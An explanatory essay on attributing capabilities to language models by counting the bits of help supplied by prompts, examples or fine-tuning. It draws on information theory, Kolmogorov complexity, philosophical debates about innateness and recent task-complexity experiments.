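# Counting the information supplied by the elicitor when attributing a capability to a model

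## The question of who supplied the information

A language model's score on a task depends partly on the help it receives. A model that fails a task often succeeds once somebody rewords the question, adds a few worked examples or trains it a little further. Anyone who wants to attribute the capability to the model then has to decide how much of the success came from the helper. One proposal is to measure the help as information, in bits, and to credit the model only with the information that the task required and the helper did not supply.

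Suppose an examiner gives two models the same hundred multiplication problems and marks the answers with a program that accepts only bare digits, such as 1692 for 47 × 36. Both models score zero. The first writes "The product is 1,692", which the program rejects because of the words and the comma. When the examiner adds "Answer in digits only" to the question, its score rises to 95. The second model already writes bare digits, but its answers are wrong. Its score stays at zero until the examiner writes out a method: multiply the first number by the units digit of the second, multiply it again by the tens digit and put a zero on the end, then add the two results. With the method, it also scores 95.

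The two models score the same as each other both before and after, yet most people would say that the model with the comma could multiply all along and that the other had to learn how. The examiner's instruction to the first, "Answer in digits only", would have suited a test of subtraction equally well. The written method given to the other is a good part of multiplication, though the model still had to work out that 47 × 6 is 282 and that 282 and 1410 make 1692. Credit for the capability is therefore a matter of degree, which a plain yes or no to "can this model multiply?" leaves out.

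Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a case in which people supplied the method. A team working with the Undiagnosed Diseases Network on rare diseases found that Claude's default approach to diagnosis differed substantially from a clinician's. They interviewed an expert, wrote down the expert's process step by step and gave it to Claude, which then performed well. It is fair to say that Claude can diagnose such cases with a clinician's written routine, but harder to say whether it can do so on its own.

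### Training and prompting

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable.

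People can add information at every later stage. A prompt is the text the model responds to, and it doesn't change the weights. A demonstration is a problem and its solution, included in the prompt, which the model can imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody collects inputs with the right outputs, known as labels, and adjusts the weights further until the labels become probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels. The model produces attempts, a person or a program gives each one a numerical score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

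The elicitor is the person trying to get the performance out of the model, together with the prompts, demonstrations, training data, rewards and choices they supply. Unlocking brings out a capability the model already had, while teaching gives it one it lacked. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call unlocking "elicitation" and explain why ordinary measurements do not cleanly distinguish it from teaching. Accuracy can improve with more training data in either case, and before any demonstration or fine-tuning, a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one to an examiner who sees only the model's behaviour.

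### The trivialization objection and the crediting rule

Under a generous definition of capability, a model can do a task if some amount of prompting or training gets it to do the task. The trivialization objection is that this definition gives almost every large network almost every capability. With enough labelled examples, a network with billions of weights can be fine-tuned to do a vast range of tasks, including tasks on which its pretraining had no bearing. For many of them, the network could even start from random weights. Saying that a particular model can translate Finnish or find flaws in software would then tell us almost nothing about that model.

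Counting only what the model does when given the bare question would imply that the model that wrote "1,692" cannot multiply, which is absurd. Somebody also chose the wording of the bare question. Allowing prompting but not fine-tuning doesn't work either, because both techniques can convey a great deal of information or very little. A prompt can contain the whole method, or even the hundred answers, while a fine-tuning run may convey nothing beyond "digits only".

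The crediting rule therefore permits every technique, but it credits the model only with the task-solving information that did not come from the elicitor. A network that starts from random weights and learns multiplication from a million labelled problems gets little or no credit, since it learned how to multiply from the labels. The model with the comma gets nearly full credit. The model that needed the method gets partial credit, and a model that reads the hundred answers off its prompt gets credit only for copying.

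Cases like the comma are the reason for the qualifier "task-solving". Donoway and colleagues treat such tasks as having two components, a format and a capability. A question like "What is 2 + 2?" has several defensible answers, such as "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and a single example may be enough to show which kind the questioner wants. In their simplified model of fine-tuning, the format holds little information and the network learns it quickly, so predictions improve fast at first, then more slowly as the capability develops. They recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself, or first putting all outputs into a standard form, to keep the early gain from format separate from the gain in capability. The model is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the advice is sound for anyone counting bits. It also implies that someone must decide beforehand which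 information belongs to the task, because a bit count doesn't distinguish information about format from information about multiplication.

The rule applies regardless of where the model got its share of the information. A model that learned long multiplication from a school textbook during pretraining gets the same credit as one that somehow worked out the method itself, because the purpose is to find out what a person using the model would still have to supply.

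That is also why the answer matters outside arithmetic. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it could help someone break into computer networks. If the capability is latent, Donoway and colleagues argue, someone with limited resources may be able to bring it out with minimal data and computing power. If it is absent, someone would have to build it, and the information required is a higher and more predictable barrier. The 2026 conference paper *Bits That Count* draws the same contrast between a model that already "knows" how to do something dangerous but has not yet met the right prompt, and a model that lacks the capability. In its experiments, a few bits, sometimes from a single example, were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. When so little information is enough, Donoway and colleagues add, computing power may be the main remaining barrier.

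Testers can also err in the other direction. If an expert writes the crucial steps into the prompt and then reports that the model completed the attack, the test has partly measured the expert's own knowledge. Someone without that knowledge could not repeat the result, so the report would overstate how much the model adds to that person's abilities.

### Bits, surprisal and code length

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so two bits settle a choice among four and three bits a choice among eight. If eight ways of writing the answer were equally likely, the examiner's line about digits supplied three bits, regardless of its length, and those same three bits applied to all hundred problems.

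Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and surprisal is the measure that copes with this. If a predictor gave an outcome probability p, the surprisal of that outcome is

−log₂ p bits.

An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. Surprisal depends on both the outcome and the predictor.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a predictor with no idea of the answer gives each option a probability of 25%, so encoding the right answer takes −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. If the predictor puts 90% on the right answer, encoding it takes only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Over a hundred such questions, the totals are 200 bits and about 15 bits. But if the predictor puts 90% on a wrong option and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other three, the right answer has a probability of 1/30 and takes 4.9 bits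 to encode, more than twice as many as when the predictor has no idea.

Entropy is the average surprisal when outcomes really do occur with the probabilities that the predictor gave them. For a distribution P it is

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

The even spread over four options has an entropy of 2 bits. The distribution with 90% on one option and the rest spread evenly over the other three has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 4.9, or about 0.63 bits. A predictor that puts 90% on one option and is right nine times in ten therefore needs an average of 0.63 bits per question to identify the right answer. It needs only 0.15 bits on the questions where it put the 90% on the right answer.

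When the true probabilities are P and the predictor uses some other distribution Q, the average surprisal is the cross-entropy,

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x).

Cross-entropy is never smaller than H(P), and it equals H(P) only if Q matches P. Somebody who picks one of the four options at random and gives it a probability of 90% will be right on a quarter of the questions and will have an average cross-entropy of about 3.7 bits per question.

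Developers also minimise cross-entropy in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where they call it the loss. For each token or label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so an ordinary training log already contains the surprisals. Most software uses natural logarithms and reports the result in nats. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits.

These numbers are useful for assigning credit because they are also message lengths. A code length is the number of bits needed to write something down so that a stated receiver can recover it. By Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, the average length per symbol with a code built on the predictor Q is the cross-entropy H(P, Q). A symbol sent alone takes a whole number of bits, but a sender who encodes a long series together can bring the total to within a couple of bits of the summed surprisals.

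Suppose a sender has the answers to the hundred multiple-choice questions, a receiver has the questions, and both have identical copies of a predictor. If the predictor gives every option equal probability, the sender must transmit 200 bits. If it puts 90% on every right answer, about 15 bits are enough, because the receiver already has the other roughly 185 bits in the form of a good predictor. This is a small-scale version of the crediting rule, with the elicitor as the sender and a language model as the receiver's predictor. Donoway and colleagues base their measure, excess description length (the information that a model absorbs from its training labels), on an exchange of this kind.

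### Description length and the shortest program

Sending answers one at a time uses more bits than necessary if they follow a rule. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and their sums have 199 possible values. If the receiver considers all 199 equally likely each time, each sum takes log₂ 199, or about 7.6, bits to send, and the whole addition table takes about 76,000 bits. The sender could instead transmit a short program for addition. A fifty-character program takes 400 bits at eight bits per character, and the receiver can then compute every sum without receiving any more bits.

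Description length counts both parts of such a message. As Donoway and colleagues set it out, the description length of data D by way of a model M is

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M),

the bits that describe the model plus the bits that the data still require once the receiver has it. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, from 1978, is to choose the model for which this total is smallest. Imperfect rules have their place in it. A crude rule that gets nine sums in ten right is shorter than the full method, but the sender must then pay for the exceptions. For a table of random numbers no rule is likely to beat the plain list.

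The principle doesn't specify which models to consider or how to describe them. Kolmogorov complexity allows every program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print x and stop. It is tiny for a million zeros. It is also small for the first million digits of π, although a predictor who saw no pattern in them would need 3.3 bits a digit to encode them, more than three million bits in all. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. In the conditional version, K(x | y), the program can also read a second string y, whose length isn't counted, so the program gets shorter if y helps.

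The choice of computer or programming language changes the length of the shortest program that produces a string by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. This difference is negligible for long strings, but for short ones it can be most of the program's length. A program that produces the addition table takes a few characters in a language with addition built in, while in a language without it, the program must spell out how to carry. Similarly, the more a trained model has built in, the less its elicitor has to write. This idea motivates both task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on a task, and the question of how much shorter that program becomes when it can use the model's weights.

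No procedure can compute K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, for every x. Finding a program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but in general we can't show that no shorter program exists. The same problem arises when measuring the help given to a model. The examiner's written method shows that this much information was enough for the model that got its digits wrong. If the examiner had tried "use long multiplication" and seen the same jump to 95, the natural reading would be that the model already had the method and lacked only the cue. The result from the long prompt alone doesn't show whether the shorter one would have worked.

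### A dispute over credit

This question arose in a dispute in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is found in viruses that infect bacteria, and its repeating DNA resembles part of CRISPR, the basis of a well-known gene-editing tool. About 950 agents, copies of Claude working with little supervision, had searched for about 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work, kept on a private Claude account, contained "essentially the same finding". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took it, but thinks it more plausible that the search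 relied on considerably more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team cannot see them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares that position with the company's technical report, which describes a search "without human intervention" followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

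The crediting rule treats these complaints differently. It counts human direction as information from the elicitor, and some of that information can be measured. The agents reduced 3,500 candidate systems to 20 written reports. If the human reviewers then picked this system from 20 that looked equally promising, their choice supplied log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. It supplied less if the reports already favoured this system. The direction in the prompt and in the second phase is harder to measure. Mestre's worry is about training data. If his notes had reached the weights, which Anthropic denies, the rule would credit the model with them, as with anything else it absorbed in training, and his complaint would be about priority and consent.

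To settle even a simple case by counting, one would first have to decide what to count, since the length of a prompt, the surprisal of a set of labels and the bits in a choice are different quantities. One would then have to estimate that quantity, although the shortest sufficient help cannot be computed. Finally, one would have to show that the number separates teaching from unlocking, so that a small count means the model already had the capability and a large one means it did not.

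## An older version of the idea: innate capacities and poor stimuli

The practice of crediting a learner with whatever the teacher did not supply is much older than information theory. Philosophers have used it to decide which human capacities are innate, meaning that they come from the learner's own constitution and not from experience. Their main argument, called the poverty of the stimulus, is that if people end up with more than their experience could have given them, the rest must have come from within. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, this form of argument goes back to Plato.

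### Socrates and the untaught boy

In Plato's *Meno* (translated by Benjamin Jowett), Socrates tries to show that what we call learning is recollection. He calls over a boy enslaved in Meno's household, who has never been taught geometry, and draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet. He asks the boy how long the side of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, twice the original length. Socrates has him work out that such a square has an area of sixteen square feet. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know.

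Socrates puts four of the original squares together into one large square and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The boy counts four half-squares inside it, compared with two in the original, and concludes that its area is eight. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates insists that he has only asked questions, and Meno agrees that the answers were all the boy's own.

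The usual complaint is that Socrates's questions give away the answer. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Nature and Nurture in Cognition* (2002), calls the exchange "notorious for its leading questions" and its hints. In the key question of the proof, Socrates points to a line "reaching from corner to corner" and asks whether it does not bisect each of the squares. The boy says yes, and this much may be his own, since he can probably see that a diagonal halves a square. But the problem was to find the line, and Socrates drew it for him.

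How much that gives away depends on what the boy was already considering. Lines that join two corners in the figure of four squares have only five possible lengths: 2 feet, about 2.8, 4, about 4.5 and about 5.7. The boy had already agreed that the side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. If he had been looking for a line between corners, only the diagonal would have been left, and he could have worked that out himself. His guesses suggest that he was thinking of whole numbers of feet, none of which is right, because the length is √8. Socrates had already nudged him away from numbers with "if you would rather not reckon, try and show me the line".

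Another exchange shows that we can't take the boy's assent as a sign that he has checked anything. When Socrates first tests the four-foot side, he asks, "And four such lines will make a space containing eight feet?" The boy is following his own guess and agrees, though the area is sixteen. In the last stretch of questioning, which begins when Socrates returns to the four-foot square, the boy gives eighteen replies. Eleven simply assent, one is "I do not understand", five are small numbers, and one is "From this", said of the line that Socrates drew. The boy contributes counting, doubling and perhaps an eye for equal halves.

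A research group in Buenos Aires has tried the dialogue on modern participants. In *From ancient Greece to modern education* (2011), Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues reported that almost half of those who had followed every question, including the step with the diagonal, could not double a square of a different size. In *Producing or reproducing reasoning?* (2017), Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman taught the dialogue as a lesson to 41 teenagers at a science camp, while 40 others did a quiet activity. Excluding nine pupils who had failed the lesson's last question, 57% of the taught group could afterwards double a square by using its diagonal, compared with none of the untaught group. The lesson clearly supplied something that the untaught group lacked. But many pupils could follow it to the end without acquiring the method, so the boy's final "Certainly, Socrates" is weak evidence that he had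 acquired it.

### Triggers and catalysts

In *The Idea of Innateness* (2011), a reprint of a 1975 essay, Stich separates two meanings of "innate". The first comes from Descartes, who compared innate ideas to innate diseases, which may be absent at birth but develop in the normal course of events. Applied to beliefs, this meaning is far too broad, because it would make the belief that water quenches thirst innate, since children normally come to hold it. Stich draws the second meaning from the *Meno*. Experience triggers a process that ends in the belief but does not supply the belief's content, much as the switch on a tape recorder starts a message that is already on the tape. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave this second meaning a more modern form. He treated experience as input and belief as output, and attributed any surplus information in the output to the mind.

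Stich thought this was little more than a metaphor until somebody explained how to compare the information in an experience with the information in a belief. Existing measures of information applied to sentences, and they assigned almost none to logical truths, so they would rule out beliefs that philosophers had often treated as the clearest cases of innate knowledge. The input-output model also makes nearly every belief partly innate. For example, if someone watches a fair sample of armadillos eat and concludes that all armadillos are omnivorous, they believe more than the evidence entails. Stich therefore thought the interesting question was how innate a belief is.

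Khalidi developed the idea into what he calls the triggering account. In *Innate Cognitive Capacities* (2007), he says a cognitive capacity is innate for an organism if the organism would come to show it under conditions that are informationally impoverished relative to the capacity. The less information the organism needs from the stimulus, the more innate the capacity is. He adds that the circumstances must be normal, but only in the sense that the organism can function properly, which excludes starvation and brain damage, for example.

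The "would" in this definition makes innateness a tendency, which Khalidi compares to the fragility of a glass, its tendency to break under a light blow. If a sledgehammer crushes the glass, we still don't know whether a tap would have broken it. Similarly, a capacity that appears in a rich environment may or may not be innate. To find out, researchers have to see whether it also appears in a poor one, usually by testing other members of the species.

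### Comparing without measuring

Khalidi accepts Stich's challenge to compare input with output but declines to quantify either. He considers information theory too blunt for the comparison because it counts any reliable covariation as information, and many features of an environment covary with the growth of a capacity without bearing on its content. He also thinks scientists already have good ways of judging whether a stimulus is poor.

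One way to compare innateness is to keep the capacity the same and remove parts of the input. Flycatchers reared in isolation sing the same song as flycatchers in the wild, so they can't have learned it by listening to other flycatchers. If a second species fails to develop its song in isolation, birdsong is more innate in flycatchers than in that species, at least relative to isolation. Deafening the birds instead may give a different ranking.

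Another way is to keep the input roughly equal and compare capacities. By about two and a half months, infants expect objects to be solid and to move on continuous paths, but they don't understand gravity and inertia until about six months. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argued that infants see about as much evidence for gravity and inertia as for solidity and continuity, and therefore that they contribute more themselves to their understanding of solidity and continuity.

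With language, researchers pick out a single rule and look for the evidence a child would need to learn it. Dupre describes a standard case in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny* (2021). English speakers turn "Xian has gone to Panama" into a question by moving "has" to the front. A child who heard only such sentences might conclude that the first auxiliary verb always moves. That rule would turn "Xian, who has been fired, has gone to Panama" into "Has Xian, who been fired, has gone to Panama?", a mistake children do not make. Yet the linguists Legate and Yang found that only 14 of the 20,651 questions in a large collection of recorded speech could help a child distinguish that rule from the correct one.

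Khalidi's approach works best in extreme cases. When a bird sings a song it has never heard, we can see without a unit of measurement that the song contains more than the bird's lessons did. The approach also works when one input is another with something removed. Other comparisons are harder. Khalidi grants that a deafened bird reared in company and a hearing bird reared alone are deprived in different ways, and that we can't rank them. Spelke's argument depends on there being as much to learn about solidity as about gravity, but infants may grasp solidity sooner because it is simpler. Whether fourteen questions are too few depends on how many a child with no built-in preference would need, which we can't learn from a count of sentences. So Khalidi is right that we can often compare without measuring, but we then get only a ranking, or the conclusion that something came from within, without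 finding out how much.

### Is there a common currency?

The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a more general difficulty with an example about corn. A plant's height depends on its genes and its environment, but neither contributes a certain number of "height particles". To judge how much each mattered, we can only compare the plant with others, and the answer depends on which plants we choose. Comparing it with genetically identical plants in a second field may show that the field made no difference, while comparing it with identical plants in a third may show that the field made a large one.

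Khalidi replies that cognitive capacities are unlike height, because stimulus and capacity both carry information. An investigator can compare a bird's song with what the bird heard, without choosing a set of other birds for comparison. This is convincing for birdsong, where input and output are both songs, but less so for a child who hears sentences and acquires a grammar, or for Meno's boy, who hears questions and ends up with a proof.

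Khalidi's answer to the armadillo problem is closer to a stipulation. He says the general ability to learn from examples may well be innate, but even empiricists, who trace most of the mind's contents to experience, accept that people are born with it. Both sides therefore exclude it and ask what else the learner contributed. That is sensible, but it makes the degree of innateness depend partly on what the two sides have agreed not to count.

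### Background conditions

Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery want science to drop the notion of innateness. One of their reasons is that development can depend on conditions that no one would think to check. Male rats, for instance, mate successfully as adults only if their mothers stimulated them as pups. If a capacity that looks innate might depend on an unnoticed condition of this kind, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the stimulus was poor.

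Khalidi, in *Should we eliminate the innate?* (2009), answers that such a condition makes no difference to whether a capacity is innate unless it carries information relevant to that capacity. If birds reared in isolation developed their song only when they had enough testosterone, the song would still be innate, because the hormone carries no information about it. In a real case, researchers reared canaries in isolation and taught them computer-generated songs that broke the rules of canary song. The birds learned these songs accurately, then dropped them at adolescence, as their testosterone rose, and sang normally. Neither the lessons nor the hormone contained the normal song, so it must have come from the birds.

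The reply depends on a judgement about which information is relevant, and Khalidi gives no formula for making it. The judgement is easy for testosterone, because a hormone level that only switches song on or off supplies at most one bit of information, far less than a song's structure contains.

### Rival accounts

Fiona Cowie and Richard Samuels avoid the problem of comparing a stimulus with a capacity. On their view, known as primitivism, a psychological structure is innate if psychology has to posit it but cannot explain how anyone acquires it. That explanation belongs to some other science, such as neurobiology.

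But many things people acquire without psychological explanation are plainly not innate. Samuels mentions hallucinations caused by a fever and knowledge of Latin gained from an imaginary pill. To exclude them, he adds that an innate structure must be one the organism would acquire in the normal course of events. Khalidi objects that some adolescent depression, which may have a chemical explanation, also arises in arguably normal circumstances. His better argument is that psychology can help explain how innate capacities are acquired. Psychologists closely study how much speech, and what kind, a child must hear before language develops, and they would have no reason to do so if triggering lay outside psychology, as primitivism implies.

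André Ariew's canalization account makes a trait innate to the degree that its development is insensitive to differences in the environment. Khalidi offers two counterexamples. Almost everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst, but they learn it from experience. Exceptional talent at chess may be largely innate, although it never shows in a person who has not encountered the game. Khalidi is more conciliatory in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind* (2015), where he treats triggering and canalization as distinct properties that tend to occur together, and triggering and learning as the ends of a continuum. The question is still open, and Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, the current survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia, deliberately leaves it aside.

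### Selecting a structure and supplying one

Dupre focuses on what the stimulus does rather than how poor it is. An environment may select or enable a structure that the organism would build by itself, or it may provide the structure's details. On his account, a trait is innate to the extent that we can explain its structure without saying that the organism extracted it from the environment.

He illustrates the difference with two machines that read strings of letters. One, E, finds the pattern in its input and reproduces it. The other, R, repeats the first letter of the input forever. Given "aaaaaa", both produce the same output. Given "ababab", E produces "ababab" and R still produces "aaaaaa". The input to R selects one of 26 outputs, which takes at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, however long the string is. The repetition comes from R itself. The example also suggests testing for the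 difference without measuring information, by changing the structure of the input and seeing whether the structure of the output changes to match. The canaries' teachers did this, and the structure of the birds' final song did not change to match.

Dupre points out that the Latin pill could work in either way. If it contained the whole of Latin in microscopic form, it would supply the language. But it might only set switches that are already in the brain. Chomsky once pictured language learning like this, with a fixed network of principles and a box of switches, where one setting gives Swahili and another Japanese. One switch might determine whether a speaker can leave out the subject of a sentence, as in the Spanish "tengo hambre", literally "have hunger". A pill that set such switches would only make available a language that the person in a sense already had.

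The contrast becomes less sharp as the number of switches grows. Setting twenty two-way switches takes only 20 bits but picks out one of about a million languages. A typist also only selects keys, yet we don't say that the keyboard wrote the letter. Dupre acknowledges that the more end-states a learner can reach, the more structure we must suppose is built in, and the simpler it becomes to suppose that the environment supplied it instead. He concludes that language acquisition involves both. By his standard, Socrates supplied a good deal, since the boy's proof follows the order of the questions and other questions would have led him elsewhere.

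The crediting rule makes the same kind of subtraction for a language model, with the elicitor's help in place of the stimulus. The point about the sledgehammer also applies to the examiner's written method for multiplication. An examiner can also use Dupre's test by altering the content of the help and seeing whether the model's answers change with it. But an organism's innate capacities are those it has apart from experience, while the rule also credits a model with what it learned in pretraining. Khalidi could also do without quantities, since he mostly needed to know which of two inputs was poorer. Calculating the model's share of a success requires measuring the help and the task in the same unit.

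## The length of the shortest program that adapts the model

The information an elicitor supplies can be measured by the length of a computer program. The length of the shortest program that solves a task measures how much information the task requires. If the program may also use a trained language model, it can often be far shorter, and its remaining length measures the help the model still needs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines these quantities and measures such programs for three models.

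Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. It holds that a language model learns almost everything in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. Supporters cited several kinds of evidence. A thousand examples can turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions well, fine-tuning can succeed by training only a set of added parameters less than 1% the size of the model, and a careful prompt can sometimes do the job with no training at all. Critics answered that on many tasks a few examples leave the score well short of its maximum. Nobody could say whether a thousand examples helped more than a long prompt. The two can be compared by treating each as part of a program and measuring its length in bits.

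### Tasks, scores and lengths

Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a scoring function that grades each output. In school arithmetic, the inputs are word problems, and the scoring function gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average grade on inputs drawn from the distribution. This average covers every possible problem, so a program that only stored the answers to an examiner's hundred problems would score close to zero.

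Task complexity is the length of the shortest program P whose score reaches a target δ:

C(T) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

This program must contain everything it uses apart from the input. Conditional task complexity is the same length when the program may also read the model's weights θ, which do not count towards it:

C(T|θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }.

Both lengths depend on the target. A program that reaches 90% also reaches 80%, so a higher target can never make the shortest program shorter.

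The information that the model contains about the task is the saving:

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ).

A version of this formula for single strings is much older. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) defines the information about y contained in x as K(y) − K(y|x), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Printing one exact string is a task with no input and no tolerance for error, so Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of task complexity. Machine learning requires the wider definition because its tasks have unlimited inputs and approximate solutions.

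The saving cannot be negative, because a program given the weights can ignore them. It can exceed K(θ), the length of the shortest description of the weights, by at most a constant, because a standalone program could include a copy of the model.

The crediting rule asks for a proportion. Dividing the saving by C(T) gives the model's share,

1 − C(T|θ)/C(T),

a step that Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest standalone program to solve 90% of some word problems takes 2,000,000 bits. With model A, a program of 20,000 bits is enough. Model A then contains 1,980,000 bits about the task, and its share is 99%. Model B still needs a program of 1,500,000 bits, so its share is 25%. If reaching 95% took another 100,000 bits with or without the model, model A's share at that target would be about 94%.

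Now take an easier task, whose shortest standalone program is 25,000 bits, and suppose that model A again needs a 20,000-bit adapting program. The model contains only 5,000 bits about this task, a share of 20%. The elicitor supplied as many bits as before, so we cannot infer a large share from a short adapting program unless we also know that the task is complex.

### Why experiments give only upper bounds

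C(T|θ) is uncomputable for the same reason as Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). A computer can approach K(x) from above by running all short programs for a few steps, then longer programs for more steps, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x. The recorded length eventually equals K(x), but the search doesn't show when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

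Approximating K(x) from below is much harder. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove that any computable function that never overestimates K(x) stays below some fixed number, however long the strings become. They also present Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a formal theory with true axioms can prove that a string has complexity of at least n only for n up to some limit. Yet simple counting shows that more than 99.9% of the strings of any given length cannot be shortened by more than ten bits, so nearly all long strings have complexity above that limit, though the theory cannot prove this of any particular one.

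If a program P reaches the target on task T, its length is an upper bound, C(T|θ) ≤ len(P), subject to sampling error in the test. For example, if a 20,000-bit program succeeds, 20,000 bits are enough. A hundred failed programs of 10,000 bits don't show that 10,000 bits are too few, because almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ others of that length remain untested.

Restricting the class of programs can make the length of the shortest one computable. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) discusses Cosma's "prompting complexity", the length of the shortest prompt that makes a fixed model produce a given text when it chooses tokens deterministically. Trying every prompt will find it, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. *The Value of a Prompt* proposes its own measure, which is quicker to compute. It treats the model and its prompt as the machine, and a record of the random choices made in sampling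 as the program. The crediting rule cannot use this measure because it leaves out the information in the prompt, which the rule has to count.

### Three ways to write the program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for three kinds of short Python programs. The simplest stores a compressed prompt, with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and places it before each question.

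Another kind of program stores an adapter, a set of small matrices that it adds to the model's layers without changing the original weights. The usual technique is LoRA. Each number in the adapter takes 16 bits, except in Bayesian-LoRA, a variant in which training also determines how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

The remaining kind of program stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, so it doesn't need to store the new weights. Fine-tuning on eight examples may change billions of weights, but the program has to contain only the eight examples and the instructions for training on them.

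Arithmetic coding with the model shortens prompts and training examples, since both are text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string AIXI. The coder starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. A has a probability of 0.45 and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides this stretch among the possible second letters. After A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, so AI gets the stretch from 0.09 to 0.36, whose width is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. After two more letters, the coder writes down a seven-digit binary fraction that identifies the final, narrower stretch. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and, at each one, reads off the letter whose stretch contains the number. Each halving of the width adds about one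 digit, so the code's length is close to the text's total surprisal.

In the data programs, the predictor is the model that the program adapts. The program decompresses a batch of examples with the model, trains the model on them, and goes on to the next batch. To save time, Vergara-Browne and colleagues added up the surprisals instead of writing the compressed files. Excess description length starts from a similar running total.

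Using the model's predictions to compress the training data makes the program much shorter. They put their biggest training set, 395,000 mathematics examples, at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or 76 bits per example. A problem and solution of 500 characters would take 4,000 bits as plain text. The model predicts most of each example, so the elicitor supplies only what the model could not predict. That includes some details nobody needs to learn, such as whether a problem is about apples or pencils, so the length of a data program overstates the useful information the elicitor supplies.

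All of this assumes that the receiver already has the model. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, with seven billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. When they counted the weights as part of the compressed file, the figure for Llama 2 rose to 1,408.9%. C(T|θ) does not count the weights, but a standalone program that used them would have to include them. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also uses a model's probabilities to bound Kolmogorov complexity, states that the sender and receiver must share the rules for splitting text into tokens, the formatting conventions and the coder as well.

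### What a few thousand bits achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and two sizes of Olmo3, which have 7 billion and 32 billion. The developers of these models publish their training data, so the team could use the version of each model from the end of the first stage of pretraining.

One task was GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps. Another was translation from English to French on the FLORES-200 dataset, scored by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The third was IFEval, in which a model has to obey rules that software can check, such as using only lowercase letters. IFEval has no training set, so the team used an Olmo3 model that had already learned to follow such rules to write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts, and kept the correct ones. Any knowledge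 that this second model contributed is in the examples, so it is included in the program's length.

On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the largest Olmo3 to 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU. Instruction following needed longer programs, and scores reached their maximum at a little over 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

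These totals are mostly overhead. The Python scripts alone take 2,080 to 8,376 bits, which leaves at most 2,278 of the 4,358 bits for any prompt or data. The baseline program, which runs the model with an empty prompt, takes 2,952 bits. Going from the baseline to 72.2% on GSM8K therefore took only 1,406 more bits, and the gain of 11.8 BLEU in translation took 1,040.

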